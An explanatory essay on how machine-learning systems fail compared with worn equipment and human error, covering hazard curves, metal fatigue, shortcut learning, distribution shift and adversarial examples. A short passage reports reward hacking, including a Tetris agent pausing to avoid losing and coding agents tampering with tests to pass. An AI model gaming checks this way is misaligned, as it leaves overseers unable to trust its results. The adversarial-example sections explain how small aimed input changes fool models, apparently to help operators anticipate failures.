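# How machine-learning systems fail differently from people and mechanical equipment, and how operators can learn to anticipate it

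## How machines wear out and how people make mistakes

A learned system, or model, is a computer program whose behaviour its developers fitted to data instead of writing it out rule by rule. Such programs now read medical scans, steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language. Most operators, the people who use these systems, supervise them or rely on their output, bring expectations from working with equipment and colleagues. They expect equipment to wear out and to give some sign of it beforehand. They expect colleagues to make mistakes on hard cases, at the end of a long shift, or on subjects the colleagues admit to knowing little about. Reliability engineers and psychologists have studied these expectations for decades, and both are only partly right even for equipment and colleagues.

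### How equipment fails

Engineers separate how a thing fails from how often it fails. A failure mode is a recurring way of failing, such as a generator bearing wearing down through abrasion or cracking from heat. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far. For example, few people die at 105 because few live that long, but those who do face a high hazard rate. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, compares the hazard rate to the reading on a car's speedometer, which holds for this instant and may change in the next.

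The usual formula for survival carries the name of Waloddi Weibull, a Swedish engineer who introduced it, as IEEE's *Weibull distribution* notes, in a paper of 1951. It gives the share of units still working at age t:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long units last, and about 37% of them are still working at age s whatever the value of k. The shape k determines how the hazard changes with age, because the hazard at age t is proportional to t^(k−1). When k is below 1, the hazard falls, as happens when defective units fail early and leave the sound ones behind. When k equals 1, the hazard is constant, so a unit that has run for years is no more likely to fail than a new one, and failures come from chance events such as bird strikes on an engine. When k is above 1, the hazard rises as units wear out.

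NIST gives the example of a fuel pump with k = 1.5 and s = 8,000 hours, in a car that runs 800 hours a year. About 30% of such pumps fail within five years. The table compares this pump with two others that have the same s and run the same number of hours a year.

| Shape k | Fails in year 1 | Fails in year 5, if it gets that far | Still working after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (early defects) | 27% | 7% | 49% |
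| 1 (random failure) | 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 1.5 (wear-out) | 3% | 10% | 70% |

Researchers have since borrowed survival curves of this sort for AI agents that fail partway through long tasks.

Textbooks often join the three cases into a single curve, called the bathtub curve for its shape, in which a product's hazard starts high, flattens and then rises. NIST presents it as the pattern for most products. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines found little support for it in their employer's records. Their 1978 report, sponsored by the US Department of Defense, sorted aircraft components into six patterns according to how the chance of failure changed with age. According to Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a trade guide to the report, only 4% of components followed the bathtub curve, and only 6%, including those, showed pronounced wear-out. Another 5% grew slowly more likely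 to fail, but their failures didn't cluster at any particular age. The remaining 89% had no wear-out zone. Most of these (68% of all components, according to Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy*) had a higher hazard when new, which then settled to a nearly constant level.

Simple parts such as tyres, brake pads and compressor blades wear out much as people expect. A complex item such as an engine has many failure modes, each with its own typical age, so its failures are spread over its whole life. Overhauling such an item on a schedule can do harm, because taking it apart and reassembling it brings back the early defects. The percentages come from one airline's fleet, and they vary between fleets. According to Reliable, NASA reviewed the United data and later studies from Sweden and the US Navy, and put age-related failures at between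 8% and 23%. Even at the top of that range, age alone is a poor guide to when most equipment will fail.

Mechanics can often predict a failure better from a part's condition than from its age, because damage accumulates and leaves traces. A worn bearing runs hot or vibrates, and a crack grows from one inspection to the next. On one airliner engine of the 1970s, the bolts that held an air seal in the turbine tended to break. Mechanics turned the fan very slowly and listened at the tail of the engine for the rattle of loose bolts. The engine could stay in service with up to three broken bolts, but if there were more, they had to look inside it within 75 hours. Such a check works only if someone can detect a warning condition and has enough time to act before the part fails.

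Mechanical trouble also tends to stay where it starts. The University of Washington teaching slide *When Machines Fail* points out that a car's engine still runs when its brakes fail. Within its normal range, a structure also responds smoothly to load, so slightly more weight on a beam bends it slightly further. Because of this smoothness, engineers can leave a safety margin between the load a part has to carry and the load at which it breaks. An engineer who has seen a beam hold twenty tonnes does not need to test it at nineteen, and can allow ten in service with some confidence that it would hold any load in between.

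### Metal fatigue, a failure mode that engineers had to learn

Inspectors now routinely look for fatigue cracks, which grow under repeated load, but early railway engineers did not understand them. In May 1842, the leading locomotive of a train to Paris broke an axle at Meudon, and at least 55 passengers died, according to Kiel University's *Fatigue*. Other axles also broke under loads they had carried many times before. Strength calculations did not predict these failures. According to IMT Mines Albi, the German wagon axles that broke around 1860 had been designed to stay within the elastic range, where metal springs back to its old shape after each load.

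Many engineers believed that repeated use slowly turned fibrous iron into weaker crystalline iron, because the broken surfaces looked crystalline. William Rankine, a Scottish engineer, objected in 1843 that the iron might have been crystalline from the start, and he proposed axles whose diameter changed gradually. The crystal theory nevertheless prevailed for the rest of the century (Petroski, *Why Things Break*, 2007). An official inquiry into iron railway structures, which followed the collapse of a bridge over the River Dee in 1847, confirmed by experiment that repeated loading weakened iron girders, but it still described the fracture in terms of crystals. James (2014) dates the end of the theory to 1903, by which time microscopes had shown cracks forming and growing in the metal. The word "fatigue" still reflects the old idea that the metal had become tired.

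People had rules of thumb for dealing with metal fatigue before they could explain it correctly. Schütz (1996), in *A History of Fatigue*, cites an 1853 French book with instructions to replace the axles of some horse-drawn mail coaches after 60,000 km and to examine those of others for cracks after 70,000 km.

August Wöhler, a railway engineer in Frankfurt an der Oder, fixed a scriber to wagon axles so that it scratched their bending onto a zinc plate, and collected readings over 22,000 km of ordinary journeys. The largest forces were about 1.33 times those from the wagon's standing weight. He then built machines that repeatedly bent and twisted test pieces until they broke. In his final report, in 1870, he concluded that repeating a stress many times can break a material even when the stress is well below what the material would survive once. How far the stress swings on each repetition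 matters most. Wöhler therefore set a safety factor of two for static strength and a further factor of two for fatigue. These factors did not apply to riveted joints and other awkward shapes, for which he required separate tests.

Eighty-four years later the same failure mode brought down two Comets, early British jet airliners. One fell into the sea near Elba in January 1954, killing 35 people, and the other fell near Naples in April, killing 21. The University of Illinois' *Fatigue Failure Examples* describes the aircraft as a static design, sized for steady loads, although the cabin expanded and contracted with every flight. Investigators enclosed a whole fuselage in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate repeated flights, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The tests indicated that a Comet cabin could fail after about 1,000 such cycles. The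 aircraft lost near Elba had been through 1,290, according to the history site This Day in Aviation.

So knowing about a failure mode in one industry did not protect designers in another. Success can also reduce safety margins. Petroski notes that bridges of the Dee type had served well since about 1830, and that engineers had responded by building them longer, with lower factors of safety. But engineers could still learn to explain a baffling failure by examining the broken part, loading an identical one until it broke in the same way, and changing one condition at a time. Schütz finds that failures in service repeatedly led to advances of this kind.

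### How people go wrong

The common vocabulary for human error comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose book *Human Error* appeared in 1990. A slip is a sound plan carried out badly, as when a nurse reaches for one vial and picks up the one next to it. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a mechanic answers the phone and then forgets the last bolt. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended, as when a doctor correctly treats an illness the patient does not have.

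Reason built on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who in 1983 described three levels at which people control their actions. At the skill-based level they act almost automatically, like a driver changing gear. At the rule-based level they recognise a situation and apply a procedure that fits it. At the knowledge-based level they have no procedure and must reason from their understanding of the problem. Slips and lapses occur mainly in skill-based work, and mistakes occur when people choose the wrong rule or reason badly.

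Colleagues can anticipate many of each other's mistakes. Working out an unfamiliar problem requires holding many facts in a limited working memory, so reasoning errors are concentrated in difficult cases. People catch their own slips by paying attention at the right moment, which is harder when they are tired or interrupted. Someone who knows no rule that fits a problem usually notices, slows down, and either asks for help or warns that their answer may be wrong. A supervisor can therefore look for mistakes by rereading the difficult files, watching the night shift and asking people how sure they are.

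None of these signs is fully dependable. Experts make slips on easy, familiar tasks because they no longer attend to each step. A person who mistakes a new situation for an old one will apply the wrong rule with complete confidence. The claim that AI mistakes are unlike human ones has to allow for these errors, since people also fail at easy tasks and while feeling sure of themselves. Slips tend to come to light quickly because the result differs from what the person meant to do. A mistaken plan can look right to the person who made it for a long time, and it often takes someone else to see the problem.

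### Software, and programs that learn from data

Even conventional software, which does not learn from data, fails differently from mechanical equipment. A program has no parts that wear or corrode. The same instructions run on the ten-thousandth day as on the first, and when they fail, it is usually because some input or sequence of events has triggered a fault that was there all along. There is no heat or rattling beforehand to warn the operator.

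The computer scientist David Parnas described a deeper difference between software and older machines when he resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for missile defence. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains that continuous mathematics describes most products of older engineering well. In those products, small changes in input always cause correspondingly small changes in output, so a design that stays within its normal range holds "no hidden surprises". A digital system instead jumps between separate states. When such systems had few states, engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has very many, but it consists largely of copies of the same small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software has far more states and little repetition, so engineers cannot test it exhaustively in either way.

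Software can give a correct answer for one input and a wrong one for a very similar input, and a wrong character in one line of code can have any effect or none. Software has no equivalent of the safety margin gained by running a beam at half its breaking load. The damage from an error can also spread. The University of Washington slide mentions the warship USS Yorktown, where in 1997 a zero entered into a database brought down the ship's computer network and its propulsion.

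Parnas considered two remedies: building software from small, well-organised modules, and replacing continuous mathematics with logic to prove programs correct. He thought both helped but were far too weak for large systems at the time. Programmers have since proved some critical programs correct, though these are mostly small. Even without a proof, a programmer can find the faulty line in the text of a conventional program, see why it is wrong and rewrite it.

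A learned system has no such line. Its developers start with a general formula containing adjustable numbers, often many millions of them, and a collection of examples. For a system that recognises road signs, each example is a photograph labelled with the name of the sign in it. During training, a computer runs a photograph through the formula, compares the output with the correct name, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for the whole collection, usually many times. Nobody writes down what a stop sign looks like. The finished system's behaviour depends on the numbers, and a programmer who reads them learns very little about why it mistook one sign for another.

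Developers evaluate a trained system on a test set, a group of examples that they must keep out of training because a system can do well on its training examples by memorising them. The share of test examples that the system gets wrong estimates its error rate on new cases, provided they are of the same sort as those in the test set.

According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US scientific advisory body, the training data act as the specification of a learned component, and that specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs. Engineers can count on similar behavior from a steel beam within its normal range, but it is much harder to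 ensure in a learned system. Mathematical guarantees exist for some narrow classes of change to the input, but the methods do not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing.

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on a system's failure rate. Suppose the system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about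 three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/n.

Makers of reliable hardware face the same problem. The more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect enough failures to prove its reliability, which NIST calls a paradox. Manufacturers get around this by running parts hotter or under heavier load, so that the same failures happen sooner, and then using a model of the physical process to estimate reliability in normal use. Learned systems have no obvious equivalent, because harder inputs may cause different failures from those in ordinary use. Testers mostly have to gain confidence by running many trials, and the rule of three applies only if those trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which people will use the system. A thousand video frames of the same street, taken on one afternoon, are closer to one independent trial than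 to a thousand.

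## Rules learned from data that nobody wrote down

An engineer who orders a pump writes down how much water it must move, against what pressure and at what temperatures. Developers of a learned system specify the task only through examples, and they accept any rule that reproduces enough of the right answers. The rule they accept for recognising cows may therefore rely mostly on things other than the cow.

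### How a bad rule passes a good test

Developers collect example inputs with their correct answers and choose a loss, a formula that assigns a penalty to each wrong answer. Training then searches for a rule that makes the average penalty over those examples as small as possible. Usually many rules achieve a small average, and training ends with one of them. The penalty depends only on the answers, so a rule that gets them right for an irrelevant reason does as well as the one the developers intended.

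Developers typically draw the training and test examples at random from the same collection, so any coincidence in one set also appears in the other. The operator then uses the system on cases from somewhere else, where the coincidence may not hold. Researchers call this difference between the training cases and the cases in use a distribution shift.

Suppose a system has to tell cows from camels in photographs. Judging by the animal's outline gives the right answer in 90% of photographs, wherever they were taken, and the wrong answer in the rest because the animal is partly hidden or badly lit. Judging by the background gives the right answer in 97% of the training photographs, since most of them show cows on grass and camels on sand. The operator's farm keeps equal numbers of both animals in the same fields, so judging by the background is right only half the time there.

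| Rule | Correct in training and on the test | Correct on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the outline | 90% | 90% |
| Follow the background | 97% | 50% |

A developer who compared these two rules by their test scores would keep the second. Letting the system use both features does not help. If the features err independently, they disagree on 12.4% of the training photographs, with the background right in 9.7% and the outline in 2.7%. The rule with the fewest errors therefore follows the background whenever they disagree. On the farm, the features disagree on half of all photographs, and the outline is right in nine out of ten of those. The system now performs no better than a coin toss, although no part has broken and every calculation runs as it did during the test.

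Ten times as many photographs from the same sources would not change the percentages, but adding photographs from farms like the operator's would. If such farms supply a fraction s of the training photographs, the background is right in 97 − 47s percent of the whole collection. Once s passes about 15%, that figure falls below 90% and the outline becomes the better guide. Adding these photographs can be fairly cheap, but the developers have to know that such farms exist.

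### Shortcuts in toy pictures and in hospitals

The background in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates another with a small neural network, a learned system built from layers of simple calculations, trained on drawings of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes were moved around, because it had learned to classify them by position. Classifying by shape would have worked equally well on the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

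The design of a network can rule out some shortcuts. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every point of an image, so it could not have separated the stars from the moons by position. Deleting a known shortcut from the data is less reliable. Geirhos and colleagues cite an Amazon hiring tool that was biased toward men because its developers had trained it on past hiring decisions. Removing applicants' names didn't remove the bias, since other details, such as the name of a women's college, also indicated sex.

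A study of chest X-rays shows how much a shortcut can add to a test score. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model they trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images reached 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

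The difference came largely from how common pneumonia was at each hospital. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% in the NIH data. A rule that ignored the picture and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. When the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from either place. It could use the metal tokens that technicians place on the patient, which appear in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Within a single hospital, where this clue is useless, the pneumonia model scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. So the Indiana score was a fair measure of how well the model had always detected pneumonia.

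Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the trained model scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on new images from the two hospitals rose to 0.899, while the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the drop may not be real. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser, so part of its high pneumonia rate reflects how staff wrote their reports.

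Testing at another hospital would not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a model may score well at identifying collapsed lungs by detecting the tube. It would score well at any hospital that uses such tubes, but would still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients arriving at an emergency department.

### The argument over texture

People recognise objects mostly by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether networks do the same, using 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, classified the pictures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, people chose the shape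 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network.

The training data help to explain this. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an outline, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Shape was seldom necessary for a good score. When the researchers repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, surface texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs named the shape 81% of the time, so the same design had learned a different rule from different data.

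Other researchers have since questioned the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed surface covered the background as well as the object. In addition, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), clearing the texture from the background is enough to raise a network's shape score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people identify the shapes and surfaces, and found poor agreement about the surfaces.

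Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shape, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that such networks depend on local shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) objected that smoothing and shuffling may not do equal damage. They replaced shuffling with distortion, estimated how much each operation blurred the differences between categories, and compared networks at matching levels of damage. All five convolutional networks then lost more accuracy when texture was removed than when shape was.

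These experiments partly answer different questions. A picture of a cat in elephant skin tests which clue a network follows when two conflict, while removing a clue tests how much the network relies on it. Despite the disagreement over texture, the finding that older networks depended on small local details more than people do still holds. How much networks depend on such details varies with training. A ResNet-50 with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures. In small-scale tests, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still mostly follow texture, and that adding guidance from language during training moves them towards shape.

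### Equal scores, different rules

In the cow example, the background was right more often than the outline, so any system that fitted the training photographs well would use the background. If the background had instead been right in 90% of those photographs, the same as the outline, the two rules would have scored the same on the test, and chance would have determined which one the system learned. On the farm, the outline rule would score 90% and the background rule 50%.

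Networks trained in the same way can score almost equally on ordinary tests but differ much more on unusual inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the chance elements of training, such as each network's starting values. On ordinary test photographs the networks averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A network's score on ordinary photographs gave little indication of how it would do on damaged ones. Networks of a larger design, first trained on a much bigger collection, also varied more on damaged photographs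 than on ordinary ones.

The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values, this time in the last stage of training. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the unfamiliar camera, but the researchers judged the extra variation too large to be explained by the small sample.

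Underspecification and the hospital shortcut need different fixes. Retraining will usually bring back a shortcut that beats the intended rule in the training data, so developers need different data. When several rules score equally well on the test, some versions of the system may already be sound, and developers can look for them with stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unfamiliar inputs. For an operator, an update that involved retraining amounts to a new product, even if the supplier reports the same test score.

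### Shortcuts in current vision and language models

The networks in these older studies mostly performed a single task. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary language, train on far larger and more varied collections, but misleading cues still cause them to make errors. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 of these models on 124 kinds of misleading cue, using ten artificial pictures for each. For example, a model may answer that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, even when the sun is plainly out. OpenAI's o3 answered 50% of the questions about these pictures correctly, compared with 85% of ordinary questions, and random guessing would have given 41%. Every model scored at least 30 percentage points lower on the pictures with misleading cues.

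The gap is that large partly because of how Yang and colleagues chose the cues. They began with the mistakes of one model, GPT-4o, and kept a cue only if it lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points. The results show how badly a shortcut can mislead a model, but not how often this happens. Human reviewers attributed only 194 of GPT-4o's 11,225 mistakes to such cues, though GPT-4o had done the first round of sorting and may have missed some.

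Extra training on the artificial pictures raised one small model's accuracy on cues it had not been trained on from 35% to 78%, but lowered its overall performance by 14%. Yang and colleagues infer that the shortcuts contribute to the models' ordinary scores, as one would expect of features that usually lead to the right answer.

A blunter test for shortcuts is to remove the information an answer should depend on. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models six standard sets of questions about pictures or videos, but left out the images without telling the models. On average they kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found the same problem even with 175 medical questions that clinicians had picked and agreed required the picture. Without the pictures, most models still scored well above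 the 20% expected from guessing, although GPT-4o scored 3.4%, largely because it often declined to answer.

A model may get these answers from the wording, from the answer options, or because the question was in its training data. If it scores high without the pictures, its score on the test is weak evidence that it can read an X-ray, though it may still use a picture when given one. All of these models now have successors. An operator could run the same check on those with cases from their own work, by leaving out the scan and seeing whether the answers change.

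### When the world changes and the model does not

A useful rule can also stop working. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google's flu forecasts. In 2008, Google researchers noticed that searches about flu in a region rose and fell with the illness, and they built a model to predict outbreaks from those searches. It was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was predicting twice as much flu as there was. After several failed repairs, Google ended the project in 2015. The company has published little about the causes, but CSET thinks people had changed how they searched, partly because Google had changed its own product.

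The flu model's failure was an example of silent decay. Unlike a worn bearing, the model gave no sign of trouble, and a forecast twice as high as it should have been looked like any other. The fault lay in the relation between searches and illness, so people could find it only by comparing forecasts with later patient counts. Conventional software also goes out of date, but often with notice, as when a government announces new tax rates and a programmer enters them.

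Decay can also be sudden and affect many models at once. CSET describes how the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted systems for online shopping, stock control and fraud detection, all of which depended on how people usually buy things. Systems of this kind performed worse and also gave poor warning that their inputs had changed. CSET considers learned systems safest where fresh data keep arriving and no single decision carries high stakes, as in translation or web search. If the true outcome takes years to appear or nobody records it, a model could be wrong for a long time before its operator finds out.

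### High scores by unintended routes

Some learned systems choose actions instead of labelling things. Their developers define a score, called a reward, and training makes actions that raise the score more likely. The reward stands in for what the developers want, but a system can sometimes raise it without doing what they want, which researchers call reward hacking. In a well-known case that Geirhos and colleagues include in their 2020 review, a program that was supposed to learn Tetris paused the game to avoid losing.

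Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can go wrong in the same way. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading model they compared it with, including much larger ones that could use the images, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers did this deliberately to expose the benchmark's weakness, but a developer who trained for the highest score could end up with a similar model by accident. Software-writing agents can also pass the tests meant to check their code by tampering with them. A designer could rule out such shortcuts beforehand only by thinking of every way to score well without doing the job.

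### Pupils also learn to the test

Animals and people also learn unintended rules. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by colour, until experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. Pupils who memorise a chapter can do better in a multiple-choice exam than classmates who have tried to understand it. Essay exams discourage memorising.

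But pupils usually know what the exam is for. A girl who has memorised how many elephants Hannibal had knows there is more to history than that, and she can study differently if her teacher asks. The pneumonia model had only images, labels and a penalty for wrong answers to indicate its purpose. Current language models narrow this difference because an operator can explain the purpose in words, but the explanation helps only to a limited extent. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to watch for misleading features, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16% to 42%, still close to guessing.

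People also rely on context, and they are often right to. A doctor on a ward full of very ill patients expects more pneumonia than one in an outpatient clinic. If the ward doctor moves to the clinic, they can adjust because they know where the expectation came from. People recognise an object faster in its usual setting, but according to Geirhos and colleagues, the absence of that setting affects people much less than it affects networks.

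Teachers can also guess which shortcuts a class will take because they were once pupils themselves, whereas developers have less to guide them. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without a single error. Zech and colleagues had to look through the images by hand to find out why. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with its colours inverted. To catch a shortcut, an examiner needs cases where it leads to the wrong answer, such as pictures of cows on sand, but won't think to collect them without first suspecting that the network relies on the background.

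## Small changes in the input that change the answer

An operator could in principle notice the changed backgrounds by comparing the farm photographs with the training photographs, but models can also fail on a picture that looks just like one they classify correctly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used a computer to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found one for every picture they tried, and it was always hard to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, meaning an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong.

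Random changes do far less damage than aimed ones. One test used images of handwritten digits, with each pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Aimed changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of the answers were still correct.

### Why a safety margin does not carry over

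An engineer can build a safety margin into a beam because the beam's response depends mainly on how heavy the load is. The engineer also knows which way of loading bends the beam most, and can test that case. A picture can be changed in a vast number of ways, since every pixel can become lighter or darker, and the pattern of those changes can affect a machine-learning system's answer far more than their size.

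Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this with the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the weights have a typical size m and each of the n inputs changes by an amount e. If every input moves in the direction that raises the score, each adds about e·m, and the score rises by about e·m·n. If the inputs move up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about e·m·√n, just as someone who takes n steps forwards or backwards at random usually ends up about √n steps from the start. The aligned change therefore moves the score about √n times as far as random noise of the same size.

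A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs, so an aligned change is about 388 times as strong as random noise of the same size. If the weights have a typical size of 0.01 and each input changes by 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, the aligned change moves the score by 5.9 and the noise by about 0.015. If the model answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero, and a photograph of a cat scores 3, the noise does not change the answer. An aligned change that lowers the score does, although nobody could see either change.

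This model has none of the sudden jumps that Parnas described in software. It responds to each pixel as smoothly as a beam responds to load, but the tiny responses add up when the pixel changes line up with the model's weights. Random changes almost never do, so testing with noise doesn't establish a safety margin against changes chosen to line up, and running thousands of trials would not help much. For the same reason, camera grain is unlikely to produce an adversarial example by accident.

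Goodfellow and his colleagues tested whether real networks behave similarly by treating a network as linear and calculating the aligned direction in one step. They changed pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves digits easy for people to read, and a network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the aligned direction than in random ones, which contradicts their assumption. The arithmetic explains how many small changes can add up, but it describes real networks only roughly and doesn't explain why training gives so much influence to patterns that nobody notices.

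### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Those patterns may help the network get answers right. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain faint patterns that correlate with the category, and that networks learn them because training favours anything that predicts the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does after the worst possible small change to the image. A dog's ears are both, but a faint pattern can be useful without being robust, because a small change can erase it or replace it with another category's pattern.

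To test this, the researchers took training pictures and chose a new label for each at random. They then altered each picture very slightly, until a standard network gave it the new label. To a person, the pictures now seemed mislabelled. One labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing would give 10%. On a simplified version of ImageNet it got 87.9% right. Networks trained in the normal way scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

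A little of that success could have come from visible traces of the alteration, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a harder test in which all the images in a category received the same wrong label. All the dogs might be labeled as cats, for instance, so that the visible shapes consistently suggested the wrong answer. The new networks still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, which was possible only if they used patterns that people do not see.

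*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people may miss these patterns because human eyesight is too coarse or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. On this view, the network is using real information. However, the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so some of the patterns could still be shortcuts that fail on pictures from elsewhere.

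The invisible patterns also help explain why an altered picture often misleads networks other than the one it was made for. Szegedy and colleagues had found that this happens even between networks trained on separate sets of pictures. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures with consistently wrong labels. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also misled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network, as one would expect if the networks rely on the same patterns.

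The account does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran has constructed some that do not use such patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap.

### Wording, order and layout in language models

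Ordinary changes to the text given to a language model can alter its answer, even when nobody has searched for a harmful change. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example from Phi-3-mini, a small model. Asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical, the model correctly answered A. When "heat" was moved to second, third and fourth place, it still answered A, wrongly. In those three versions it gave "heat" 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and nearly all the rest to the first option. The content of the options affected the model, but their position affected it more.

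Prompts often contain a few solved examples before the question. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks as the separator between these examples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, three small models scored between 18 and 29 percentage points lower with the worst mark than with the best. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all the marks was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so the question mark was an unusually bad choice. A version of Llama nearly nine times as large as the one in the main comparison was no less sensitive to the choice of mark.

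Part of this variation comes from how the answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, put questions to seven models in twelve wordings. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under a common method that scores the probabilities a model assigns to the options. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to 0.5. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found, in 140,000 outputs from four models, that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer. Answers that can't be extracted would still be failures for an operator whose software reads them automatically.

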